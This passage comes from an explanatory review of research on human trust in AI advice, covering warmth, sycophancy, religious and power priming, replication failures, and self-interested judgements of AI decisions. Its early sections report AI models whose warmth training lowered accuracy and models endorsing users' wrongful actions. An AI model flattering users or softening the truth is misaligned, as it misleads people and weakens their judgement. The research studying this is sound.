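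The researchers ruled out several other explanations. Models trained on direct, unemotional "cold" versions of the same replies were about as accurate as before, or more accurate. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which did worse on one of them. So they had mostly kept their abilities but were less likely to give a correct answer in conversation. The warm replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

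Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, had weaker and less consistent effects. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn the link between warmth and lower accuracy from human writing, in which kind people often soften the truth. They do not claim that every way of making a model warm would have this result, and a developer who rewarded warmth and accuracy together might avoid the problem.

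Warmth is useful in a reply meant to comfort, but it doesn't indicate that a medical answer is right. In these models, warmer answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. Users would struggle to notice this because they normally see only one version of a chatbot and can't compare it with a colder one.

### Do warmth and a humanlike manner win people over?

Warmth would do less harm if people ignored it. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people in the UK to imagine a city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside money for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4 that argued against the experts, and then decided again.

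The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but its tone was either neutral or warm, with praise and emojis, and its explanations were either untailored or related to the person's job or hobbies. The neutral, untailored version reduced confidence in the experts most. Warmth alone and tailoring alone each weakened the assistant's effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but the version that was both warm and tailored was about as persuasive as the neutral, untailored one.

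None of this detectably changed what people decided. Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, whichever version they used. Everyone talked to an assistant, so the experiment does not show how many would have changed their minds anyway. People who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow it, another case in which people's reliance on AI did not match their trust in it.

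Emojis and "Great question" convey little warmth, and people working on a fictional budget have no reason to want comfort. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of warm and humanlike features with 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Participants chatted with GPT-4o in their own language about everyday subjects such as food. The most humanlike version had a human name, varied the speed and length of its replies, wrote informally, showed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions.

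People rated this version as about 0.4 points more humanlike than the most machinelike one on a five-point scale, and sent it more messages (*d* = 0.25), but they did not trust it more. In a game with real rewards, where people could entrust up to 100 points to the AI, the two versions received almost the same amount (*d* = 0.002). The researchers could rule out a difference as large as *d* = 0.20. People also did not see the humanlike version as more competent or intelligent, which may explain why trust did not increase.

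The averages may hide differences between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in humanlike versions, while Japanese participants reported less trust in one that had a humanlike design but an unsociable manner. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory because each used about 100 people per version. The meta-analyses were also inconclusive about humanlike features.

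In an earlier survey of 1,100 people in ten countries, the same team asked what made a chatbot seem human or not. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether the chatbot understood their point of view, and 23% its speed. Unlike a name, an emoji or an artificial pause before replying, understanding the user is a fair signal of answer quality, because a system that has misunderstood a question will probably answer it badly.

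### Flattery

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with and validate users even when they are wrong. It is separate from warmth, which concerns a reply's tone rather than whether it agrees with the user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models endorse users' actions, and then tested how this affects people.

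Researchers gave 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, three sets of messages. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, human replies endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher on average. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these users had behaved badly, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one case in which a visitor hung rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The top human reply was that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the visitor's intention to clean up commendable.

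The third set was 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Of the models' replies that clearly took a side, 47% were endorsements, but the typical model clearly took a side on only 1,432 of the statements.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds of live chat with a model set either to take their side or not to. The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on seven-point scales.

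| | Imagined conflict, tone also varied | Imagined conflict, source label also varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
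| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. The effects were smaller for people's own conflicts than for imagined ones, but a single conversation still had an effect. In letters to the other person, about 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. One reason may be that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

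Neither a warm, humanlike style nor the belief that a person wrote the reply made a clear difference to whether people thought they were right or wanted to make amends. People trusted the supposed human more, especially for integrity, but the same words influenced them just as much when they came from an AI. Similarly, people in the moral advice experiments rated the philosopher as more reliable but did not follow his advice more.

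People who saw the adviser as objective were more affected by sycophancy, and some participants called models "fair" or "honest" when the models had merely agreed with them. The machine heuristic can make flattery more convincing because users may mistake a machine's praise for a neutral judgment.

These experiments compared agreement with criticism, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them doubt. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version, partly because people often read neutral replies as mild approval. The live-chat result does not necessarily reflect bias in every case, since some participants may have been in the right. It does show that the adviser's stance influenced participants, even though the researchers had fixed that stance in advance.

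### Compared with which humans?

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University wrote about the research in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter published in *Science* in July 2026. Its main objection, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), is that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not reflect how people talk to each other in real life, where they also flatter their friends. Meng also warned that less sycophantic systems might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

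Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison depends on the role people expect AI to play. They had chosen outsiders with no stake in the conflict because many users see AI as a neutral outside opinion. Their findings also held when they used judgements from paid online workers. They accepted that no single human baseline is perfect, and left open whether close friends would agree with users more or less than strangers.

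Meng's objection matters for the claim that AI flatters more than people do. A friend who hears one side of a quarrel might well endorse it more than 39% of the time, and the human rate on the Reddit posts was 0% because the researchers chose only posts that the community had condemned. But the objection does not apply to the experiments on users, which compared one AI reply with another and needed no human baseline. Even if friends were just as sycophantic, the flattering replies would still have made people less willing to apologise.

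### When agreement is evidence

Agreement from an adviser is worth something if the adviser would have disagreed had the user been wrong. In terms of odds,

odds that the user is right, after agreement = odds before × (how often the adviser agrees when the user is right / how often it agrees when the user is wrong)

Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that they behaved well in an argument. A candid adviser sides with 90% of users who behaved well and 30% of those who didn't, so its agreement triples the odds and should raise the user's estimate to 75%. A sycophantic adviser sides with 95% of users who behaved well and 90% of those who didn't, so its agreement should raise the estimate only to about 51%. In the live-chat experiment, the researchers chose which side the model would take before participants described their conflicts, so its agreement should not have changed participants'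 views.

A system that changes its answer in the user's favour may be sycophantic or may be responding rationally to new information, and Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2026) point out in *BASIL* that the two are hard to tell apart. If a user asking about a quarrel adds that they had already apologised twice, a good adviser may take a kinder view of them, but if the user adds only that they feel sure they were right, the adviser has learned little about the quarrel and has little reason to change its verdict.

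The formula is also harder to apply than it looks, because the user must estimate how often an adviser agrees with people who are wrong, and most users see only its replies to themselves. A user who has asked about a quarrel can partly remedy this by describing it from the other person's side in a separate conversation. If the system agrees with both accounts, its agreement with either is little evidence that the account is right.

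## Religious reminders, religious belief and other primes

A chatbot's tone and explanations are part of the answer a user judges, but psychologists have also tested influences unrelated to the answer or the system. In a priming experiment, researchers bring an idea to people's minds and see whether it changes a later, unrelated judgement. For example, they might ask people to write about God and then ask whether they would prefer investment advice from a person or a program. Researchers call having God in mind "God salience".

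Researchers can study two separate questions, whether a reminder of God changes a person's choice and whether religious people treat AI differently from other people. An experiment can answer the first by giving the reminder to a random half of the participants. The second is usually studied with surveys, which make it hard to separate the effect of religion from that of related factors such as age, income and politics. The answers can also point in opposite directions. For example, a churchgoer might distrust AI more than her atheist neighbour does, but be slightly more willing to use it just after praying than she usually is.

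### Eight experiments on thinking about God

*Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reports eight experiments with 2,462 people in total. Karataş and Cutright preregistered all eight, recording their plans before collecting the data.

The experiments began with a cue meant to make a randomly chosen half of the participants think of God. In one, people wrote about what God meant to them. Others used subtler cues, according to *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, an article from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, where Cutright works. For instance, patients in a dental clinic's waiting room heard either music that evoked God or secular music. The researchers also compared the choices of people nearer to and further from a place of worship.

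Participants then considered human and AI recommendations about things such as films, food, mutual funds, dental procedures and romantic partners. Those with God in mind relied less on the human recommender and were more willing to consider the AI. The reminder did not make people prefer AI overall. Cutright told Fuqua that people usually have a fairly strong preference for humans, and that with God in mind the split is "probably closer to 50/50 in many situations".

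To explain the effect, Karataş and Cutright propose that thinking about God makes people feel small, which makes them notice that humans are fallible and so rely less on human advice. Two of the experiments tested this explanation. Another tested a rival explanation, that people link God with AI because both seem mysterious, and did not support it.

Even if each link in such a chain is real, the overall effect can be tiny, because the effects of the links multiply. Suppose the reminder makes people feel smaller by half a standard deviation, each standard deviation of smallness raises belief in human fallibility by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of that belief raises acceptance of AI by 0.3. The reminder would then raise acceptance by 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045 standard deviations, which is too small to notice in practice.

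The chain also explains why people would think less of human advisers, but not why they would think better of AI. The "deferred trust" study of Colombian students has the same gap.

A religious reminder that makes a patient feel small before God doesn't help them judge whether a particular dentist or program is more likely to recommend the wrong procedure. Human advisers are fallible, but people also build AI systems, and those systems make mistakes too.

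A final study used data on 53,563 people in 21 countries and their use of robo-advisers, automated services that give investment advice. Karataş and Cutright present the results as corroborating the experiments. However, these data can only address the question about religious people, because nobody randomly assigned investors to be reminded of God. People in more religious places may also differ in how easily they can find or afford a human adviser, and a large sample doesn't rule out that explanation.

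### Five attempts to repeat the result

*Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?* (Moore, Schroeder and colleagues, 2024) reports close replications of the five original experiments that were run online. None of the five produced an effect statistically different from zero. The results in the table come from FORRT's online atlas of replications, in the entry *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*.

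| Original study | What it tested | Effect in the replication (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the reminder changes choices | 0.03 |
| 2a | Whether the reminder changes choices | 0.02 |
| 2b | Whether the reminder changes choices | 0.03 |
| 2c and 2d | Whether the reminder changes choices | Not repeated |
| 3 | Feeling small and seeing humans as fallible | 0.00 |
| 4 | Feeling small and seeing humans as fallible | Not repeated |
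| 5 | Whether God and AI both seem mysterious | No clear effect |

The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one thing that goes with variation in another. With an *r* of 0.03, the reminder would account for 0.09% of the variation in people's willingness to use AI (0.03² = 0.0009). For two groups of equal size, this *r* corresponds to a *d* of about 0.06. Roughly 52% of people who had thought about God would then be more willing to use AI than the average person who had not, compared with 50% if the reminder did nothing.

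A researcher would need about 8,700 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. The eight original experiments averaged 308 participants, and an experiment of that size would have about an 8% chance. If the true effect is close to 0.03, a series of positive results from samples of that size would be very surprising.

An experiment too small to detect an effect can also produce a result that is "not statistically different from zero", but four estimates between 0.00 and 0.03 suggest that any effect is small. Even if each replication had only 300 participants, about the original average, the four together would make an *r* above roughly 0.08 unlikely. That is a *d* of about 0.15, close to the average dislike of AI in the meta-analysis by Li and colleagues.

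Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they did not repeat the other three experiments and cannot explain why the results differed. This means no second team has repeated the dental clinic experiment, though it would be odd if background music in a waiting room changed people's choices when writing about God did not. They conclude that the evidence is "less compelling" than the original paper claimed, which is mild wording given that all five replication attempts failed.

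### The original authors' reply

Karataş and Cutright (2024) argue in *Reply to Moore et al* that the effect depends on how well participants carry out the task meant to bring God to mind and on what they already think of AI.

Careless participants would weaken an effect, but only in proportion to their share of the sample. Someone who types two words about God and moves on may not have God in mind at all. If the task has an effect of *d* = 0.3 on people who do it properly and half of the participants ignore it, the average effect is still 0.15. For the average to fall to 0.06, four out of five would have to ignore it.

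Dropping the careless participants can also create a false effect. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but people who write thoughtfully about God are probably more religious than those who don't. If researchers keep only the thoughtful writers in the God group, the groups are no longer alike, and any difference between them might come from how religious the participants already were, or from whatever makes people take surveys seriously. Researchers could run a fairer test by giving everyone an unrelated writing task first, selecting the careful writers, and only then assigning them at random to write about God or something else.

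The point about prior attitudes is more plausible. A reminder that works by reducing aversion to AI can have little effect on people who have none. Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion has faded in recent years, so participants in the replications may have had less of it to reduce. Researchers could test this by asking people about their attitudes to AI before the writing task and checking whether the reminder works on those who dislike it. The explanation needs such a test, with new participants, because Karataş and Cutright proposed it after seeing the replications fail. Even if it is right, the original finding would apply to fewer people as attitudes to AI improve.

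### Feeling small without preferring AI

Hitsuwari, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) examined the proposed chain more closely in Japan in *How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences*. They asked participants to write about either God or their daily activities, then answer questions about how small they felt and how imperfect humans are, evaluate AI-generated art and make investment decisions. One study compared 168 people from three religious groups, and another compared 120 Christians and Shintoists.

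In both studies, writing about God made people feel smaller, but it did not change how imperfect they thought humans were or whether they preferred AI. The proposed chain therefore seems to have failed at the second step, from feeling small to seeing humans as imperfect. The change in feeling is also evidence that participants did not simply ignore the writing task.

Hitsuwari and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the American ones because of culture. People who see gods or spirits in nature may regard the divine as close to them and more of an equal, so feeling small need not make them think about human failings. In their data, such animistic tendencies predicted how small people felt in one study and how much they accepted imperfection in the other. But the two countries may not differ, since Moore and colleagues also found no effect using the original American procedures.

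The Japanese samples were too small to be conclusive on their own. With 168 people in two equal groups, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if *d* is about 0.43 or more. With 120 people, the minimum is about 0.51.

### Other religious primes that failed

Another finding about reminders of God ran into problems before Karataş and Cutright's did. In 2015, Kupor, Laurin and Levav reported that such reminders encourage people to take more risks, as long as the risks are not immoral. They suggested that this happens because believers expect God to protect them. All nine of their studies gave statistically significant results.

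A record like that is slightly suspicious, because studies sometimes miss even real effects. If each of nine studies has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, all nine will detect it only about 13% of the time (0.8⁹). If each has a 50% chance, all nine will detect it about once in 500 attempts.

*Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* describes two preregistered replications with 1,104 people in total. The British Psychological Society reports that Will Gervais of the University of Kentucky and colleagues followed two of the original experiments exactly, but with many more participants. They found no evidence that thinking of God made people choose riskier behaviour. When they combined their results with those of the original experiments, the data were about 11 times more likely if the reminders had no effect than under the standard alternative hypothesis they used. FORRT's *Anticipating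 Divine Protection?* lists one further replication, from a collection of student projects, and it also failed.

In a similar case, a well-known experiment with fewer than 60 people suggested that looking at Rodin's sculpture *The Thinker* weakens belief in God, supposedly by putting people in an analytical frame of mind. Orbiter's *Rodin's "The Thinker" Doesn't Turn You Into an Atheist, After All* reports that a repeat with more than 900 people at two religious universities and a community college found no overall effect.

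Reminders of God may still affect some behaviour. The failed replications concern particular tasks, and a reminder might matter more for a choice with a religious meaning, such as whether to lie, than for a choice between two investment advisers. But the claims about risk and about AI both held that a brief reminder could change an ordinary choice through a feeling about God, and in both cases other researchers found no effect when they tried to replicate a series of encouraging results. A new claim of this type deserves little confidence until a second team has replicated it with a large sample.

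### Are religious people more open to AI?

Even if reminders of God have little effect, religious people could still respond to AI differently from others. Cutright told the Fuqua School of Business that religious people have a stronger preference for AI recommendations than non-religious people do, and that companies might therefore introduce them in more religious areas first. Other research gives mixed support for this advice.

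The most detailed evidence in its favour comes from Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*. They surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September, in samples chosen to balance sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Participants reported how religious they were, how often they prayed and attended services, and how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot.

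| | March 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between seeing oneself as religious and asking AI for moral advice | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Correlation between prayer and attendance and asking AI for moral advice | 0.31 | 0.33 |

A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation, compared with about 0.1% for the correlation of 0.03 in the replications on God salience. The link between religious practice and asking AI remained after Zheng and colleagues adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics.

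Participants also reported how often they sought moral advice from 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI. Those who prayed and attended services more also consulted these sources more. This general habit of seeking advice statistically accounted for about 81% of the link between religious practice and asking a chatbot in the first survey, and about 66% in the second. Religious people may therefore ask AI about moral problems mainly because they seek moral advice more in general. That is different from preferring AI to a human adviser, which is the subject of Cutright's advice to companies.

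Zheng and colleagues considered several other explanations. One was that people who believe in objective moral truths should care less about who delivers them. More religious participants did believe more strongly in objective morality, but this belief accounted for at most 4% of the link. Seeing chatbots as humanlike and respecting authority each seemed to explain part of the link when considered alone. Neither added anything once the researchers controlled for the general habit of seeking advice and for how far people saw chatbots as trusted moral authorities.

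Part of the correlation could also come from the questionnaire. The questions about prayer, attendance, asking a chatbot and asking other sources all used the same seven-point scale, from "never" to "once a day or more". People who pick high numbers whatever the question would strengthen the correlations between all these answers, as in the research on the machine heuristic. That might partly explain why asking AI correlated more strongly with religious practice than with seeing oneself as religious. The researchers expect a bias in the other direction, since religious people might be embarrassed to admit asking a chatbot for moral guidance. Records of what people ask chatbots would be better evidence than either guess.

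*God or the Machine?* (2026) reports nearly the opposite pattern. More religious people had more negative attitudes toward AI in both of its samples. The study measured anxiety about AI among 1,021 Chileans in a nationally representative sample, and asked 411 religious Americans whether they saw AI as a threat. One possible explanation is an aversion to "playing God". Another is that a machine that seems to think might appear to challenge the belief that God created humans in his own image.

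Other findings fall on both sides:

- Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, report that religious people in the United States and around the world are less favourable to automation than non-religious people. This held after they adjusted for attitudes to science.
- *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students*, a 2024 study in Poland and the United Kingdom, associates greater religiosity with more willingness to trust AI.
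- Fel and Kozak (2025) found that Christians had moderate and slightly positive feelings about AI, while non-believers had the most varied and intense feelings.

#### Do the measures explain the difference?

Some of the conflict probably comes from what the researchers asked. People's trust in AI and their reliance on it often differ, so a believer might ask a chatbot how to make peace with her sister and also fear what AI will do to society.

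This cannot be the whole explanation, because the more religious participants did not merely use AI while disapproving of it. In both of Zheng and colleagues' surveys, people who prayed and attended services more often agreed more that chatbots are trusted moral authorities, although the link in the second survey could be due to chance once the researchers adjusted for demographics. In the first survey, they also rated chatbots as better at giving moral advice.

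The kind of AI people had in mind may matter more. Zheng and colleagues asked about a chatbot that gives advice, whereas *God or the Machine?* looked at anxiety and threat, which bring to mind AI's effects on the world. Jackson and colleagues asked about "automation", which may bring to mind lost jobs. A religious person could judge an AI adviser favourably and AI's effects on the world unfavourably without inconsistency.

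The samples also differ. All the Americans in *God or the Machine?* were religious, so that part of the study compares more religious people with less religious ones and leaves out atheists and agnostics. Those two groups made up about 24% of Zheng and colleagues' first sample and 30% of their second. If the least religious believers were the most relaxed about AI and atheists were as worried as the devout, the two studies could reach opposite conclusions in the same country. Fel and Kozak found that non-believers have especially varied feelings, so it is risky to treat them as one end of a single scale.

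The simplest way to find out whether religious people accept or reject AI would be to ask the same people how often they use it for advice, whether they follow that advice, and how they feel about AI in general. Until researchers have done that in several countries, "religious people accept AI" and "religious people reject AI" are both too broad. Even the claim that religious people ask AI for moral advice more often rests on self-reports from Americans in 2025, and people who ask for advice may not follow it.

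### Does AI weaken religion?

Religion may affect how people respond to AI, but working with AI may also make people less religious. If it does, the people most comfortable with AI will tend to be less religious, even if religion doesn't put anyone off AI.

Jackson and colleagues had half of the 1,400 people in an experiment read about three advances in AI, such as ChatGPT. The other half read about three scientific advances in similar fields, such as a finding about the brain area involved in producing sign language. Everyone rated how much each advance increased or decreased their religious conviction. Ratings were 0.71 points lower for AI than for science. The difference was 1.05 points among religious people. Among non-religious people it was only 0.19 points, which could be due to chance.

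Participants also saw AI as less connected with the laws of nature than the scientific advances. Jackson and colleagues argue that this explains the effect. On their account, people turn to God partly for help with problems beyond human ability, and AI makes such problems look solvable by humans.

The experiment asked people to report a change in their own conviction, which is less reliable than measuring their conviction before and after. Someone who reads about ChatGPT and is then asked whether it strengthens or weakens their faith can easily guess what the researchers are testing. No group read about something neutral, so the gap might have arisen partly because the scientific discoveries strengthened people's faith, for instance by making nature seem well designed. Also, the effect Jackson and colleagues tested for was temporary.

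Their longer-term evidence covers far more people but is less direct. Across 68 countries from 2006 to 2019, the share of people who called religion an important part of daily life fell by about 3% per decade where there were many industrial robots and hardly changed where there were few. In a New Zealand survey that followed people for 11 years, those whose jobs were more exposed to AI had about 40% lower odds of believing in God than people with average exposure, after adjustment for income, age, gender, politics and contact with other sciences.

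Both measures are limited. Factory robots differ from chatbots, and the New Zealand study estimated exposure to AI from how important programming was in a person's occupation, so it may mostly have found that programmers tend not to believe in God. A better test follows the same people as their jobs change. Among the 5,542 people who took part at least six times, greater exposure went with less belief within the same person, but the relationship was weak, with an odds ratio of 0.98 (1 means no relationship).

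AI in a religious role may also put believers off. In a separate 2023 paper, *Exposure to robot preachers undermines religious commitment*, Jackson and other colleagues found that people thought a robot preacher less credible than a human one and donated less after hearing it. Congregations often expect preachers to believe what they preach and to make sacrifices for it, and a robot can do neither. Someone who finds its sermon less credible for that reason may be judging it on its merits rather than showing algorithm aversion. People likewise have a reason to value sympathy less when it comes from a machine. The result is also weak evidence of how willing religious people are to let a program choose their investments.

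### Feeling powerful

Ren and Hu (2026), in *Feeling powerful and less emotional*, used a different prime, a feeling of power. They argue that aversion to AI comes largely from an emotional reaction to anything that is not human, and that people who feel powerful rely less on their emotions. If so, making people feel powerful should make them less averse to the same AI.

They ran three studies with 1,240 people in total:

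- In study 1, people did a role-playing task that made them feel more or less powerful, then said whether they would prefer medical care from an AI or a human.
- In study 2, the researchers used a subtler cue, based on wording, and measured people's willingness to use medical AI and their satisfaction with it, compared with a human provider.
- In study 3, the researchers tested the explanation by comparing a decision where feelings matter a lot, choosing a romantic partner, with one where they matter less, choosing a financial product.

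Ren and Hu report that feeling powerful reduced aversion in the first two studies, and that the third supported their explanation. One strength of the experiments is that they varied people's state of mind while keeping the AI's features the same, so the quality of the service cannot explain a difference between the groups. Another is that they used more than one way of creating a sense of power.

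Ren and Hu's evidence is still early, however, because it comes from three studies by one team. Karataş and Cutright's work on God had looked stronger, with eight preregistered experiments and about twice as many participants, but it fell short when other researchers repeated five of them. Ren and Hu's studies averaged about 413 people, which is reasonable for comparing two groups. That size is much less adequate when different people rate the AI and the human, because the researchers must then test whether the prime changed the gap between the two ratings. With 413 people in four equal groups, a study has an 80% chance of detecting such a change only if it is at least 0.55 standard deviations, and few effects in this field are that large.

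The researchers also excluded people whose written responses in studies 1 and 3 were clearly irrelevant or incomplete. This rule is common and sensible, but it raises the same problem as the argument about careless participants in the God experiments. If writing about having little power is unpleasant, more people in that group might do it badly and be excluded, and the two groups would then differ in more than how powerful they feel. Reporting the number of exclusions in each group, and the results with everyone included, would show whether the exclusions affected the findings.

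Ren and Hu's explanation is also in some tension with the meta-analyses. Under it, how emotional a decision is matters, but when Qin and colleagues sorted decisions by how emotional or analytical they were, this did not help predict where people would prefer AI. Both could be right, since Ren and Hu's claim is about the effect of feeling powerful, not the average preference. But study 3 compared only dating with finance, which differ in many ways besides emotion, including how well people expect a program to perform.

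Karataş and Cutright say that people accept AI more when they feel small, and Ren and Hu say that people accept it more when they feel powerful. Both claims can be true, because a person can feel tiny beneath the night sky and still feel in charge at work, and the two explanations involve different steps. But if opposite-sounding feelings can both produce the same result, a researcher could have explained almost any outcome. One large experiment could test both ideas by randomly assigning people to write about God, a time they had power, a time they lacked it, or an ordinary day. It would then measure how small and how powerful everyone felt, and offer them a real choice between a human adviser and an AI with the same stated accuracy.

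Even if the power effect holds up, powerful people may not judge AI better. Ren and Hu describe the change as a reduction in emotional bias. That may be right for a patient who would otherwise reject an excellent diagnostic program out of unease. But a prime that reduces reluctance in general would also make people more willing to accept a poor program. To find out whether feeling powerful improves judgement, researchers would have to offer people both good and bad AI advice and see whether the prime helps them tell the two apart.

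## Self-interest, prior opinion and moral conviction

People often have a stake in an AI decision, or an opinion about what it should be. Motivated acceptance means judging a decision-maker by whether one likes its decision. For example, a job applicant may call a hiring program objective after it shortlists her and crude after it rejects her, though she has learned nothing more about how it works.

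### Good news and bad news from a machine

*For Me or Against Me* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reports six experiments with 2,794 people. In the first, 177 students in Asia imagined being an intern disputing credit for a project with another intern. The decision-maker was either a personnel manager with ten years' experience or an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to receive both the credit and a return offer, or neither. In the second, 421 Americans imagined a similar dispute over a bonus. The table gives results in points on a seven-point fairness scale, and an asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance.

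| | Interns' dispute | Bonus dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the manager's rating when the participant lost | 1.84 | 2.35 |
| Fall in the AI's rating when the participant lost | 0.89 | 1.51 |
| AI compared with manager, participant won | −0.23* | −0.31* |
| AI compared with manager, participant lost | +0.72 | +0.53 |

Whether people won or lost mattered more than who or what made the decision. Winners and losers read about the same dispute and procedure, so the losers had little reason to think the decider less fair unless they were already sure they deserved to win. Choi and Chao note that people often overestimate their own contributions.

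Losing reduced people's ratings of the AI less than their ratings of the manager. Choi and Chao argue that people who lose pay more attention to who made the decision, and that they think a machine has no emotions to distort its judgement. A lack of emotion is relevant if the concern is spite or favouritism, but an unemotional system can still learn discrimination from old personnel records.

In another experiment, 218 students clicked on dots as they appeared on a screen. All then learned that either an AI or a research assistant had judged their practice round unsatisfactory and that they had to do five more rounds. They rated the AI as fairer, apparently because it seemed unemotional, not because it seemed objective. Students who rated the decider as fairer also scored higher in the final round, and Choi and Chao interpret the higher scores as a sign of greater engagement. However, the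 students gave their ratings after that round, so doing well may have made their ratings more generous.

In two experiments about an employee who caused a car accident while speeding, the AI's advantage appeared when the penalty was dismissal, but not clearly when it was a three-month suspension.

The AI's advantage in perceived fairness also shrank in the largest experiment, where all 1,092 participants lost a bonus dispute and the manager and the AI worked from the same company manuals. Based on the published coefficients, people rated the AI about 0.29 points fairer than the manager, or about 0.16 points fairer if they had also read that AI can copy human biases. Choi and Chao conclude that the reminder reduced the AI's advantage, but they did not test the difference between the two AI groups, which was 0.13 points and could easily be due to chance.

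### Does a rejection sting less?

Yalcin, Lim and colleagues found a different result in ten studies of customers, reported in *Thumbs Up or Down*. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Do Customers React When Their Requests Are Evaluated by Algorithms?* gives the example of a bank that uses either an algorithm or a loan officer to accept or reject a loan application. People reacted less positively to an acceptance when it came from an algorithm, contrary to what managers had predicted. According to Penn Today, they were equally unhappy with a rejection whether it came from an algorithm or a person.

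The researchers argue that people like to take credit for good news, which is easier when another person has recognised their merits. Co-author Stefano Puntoni told Knowledge at Wharton that customers blame the decision-maker for bad news "no matter who or what made the decision".

Both teams found that machines compare better with humans when delivering bad news than good news. The teams disagree about whether a machine's rejection is more acceptable than a human's. Differences in what they measured may explain part of this disagreement, since a customer can consider a rejection fair and still think less of the bank.

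Choi and Chao suggest another explanation, that Yalcin and colleagues studied people hoping to gain something, whereas their own participants already belonged to an organisation and risked losing something. This fits the speeding employee, who could lose a job, but a bonus and a return offer look more like gains. An experiment could test this by describing the same sum of money to some people as a new payment and to others as one they already receive.

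Research on hiring is also mixed. Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected by an AI*, cite studies in which applicants rated AI as fairer than human recruiters, less fair, or about equally fair. In their own experiment, 921 people imagined receiving a rejection letter after an AI or a human had assessed them. Participants rated the outcome, the process and their treatment more highly when given an explanation, whether an AI or a human had made the decision. Employers therefore cannot count on AI to make a rejection easier to accept, and giving reasons may help more.

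### Verdicts that fit a person's politics

People without a personal stake in a decision may still want it to go a certain way. Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, ran three preregistered experiments with 804 people. Participants read that an AI system had flagged an unusual pattern in an official's decisions. Some patterns would trouble liberals, such as a loan manager rejecting an unusual number of same-sex couples. Others would trouble conservatives, such as a judge ruling unusually often against companies accused of pollution.

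People were more willing to act on verdicts that fitted their beliefs. In the first experiment, participants were on average more willing to investigate the officials whose behaviour would trouble liberals. This gap narrowed by 0.31 standard deviations for each standard deviation a participant was more conservative. The gaps in trust in the AI and in its perceived fairness narrowed by 0.13 and 0.14, but either result could be due to chance. In the second experiment, all three effects were about 0.2 and unlikely to be due to chance.

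The third experiment directly measured participants' views on LGBTQ+ rights and the environment, and asked whether the official should be suspended during an investigation. Agreement with the verdict again raised willingness to act and perceived fairness, but it clearly affected trust only in the LGBTQ+ cases. General attitudes toward AI predicted trust at least as strongly as agreement did.

Willingness to act is the least convincing evidence of bias here, because someone who considers discrimination against gay couples a serious wrong has a reason to want an investigation, whoever detects the pattern. Judgments of trust and fairness are more convincing, because a reader's politics does not affect whether a program counted loan decisions correctly.

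Even trust can reasonably depend on prior beliefs. Suppose a person has good grounds for being 90% sure of something, and thinks an AI is equally likely to be a good adviser that is right 90% of the time or a useless one that is right 50% of the time. If the AI agrees with the person, the chance that it is a good adviser rises to 62%. If it disagrees, the chance falls to 26%. Liu and Moore likewise accept that the effect of agreement on trust is not necessarily a bias. It is a bias if the person had no good grounds for being so sure.

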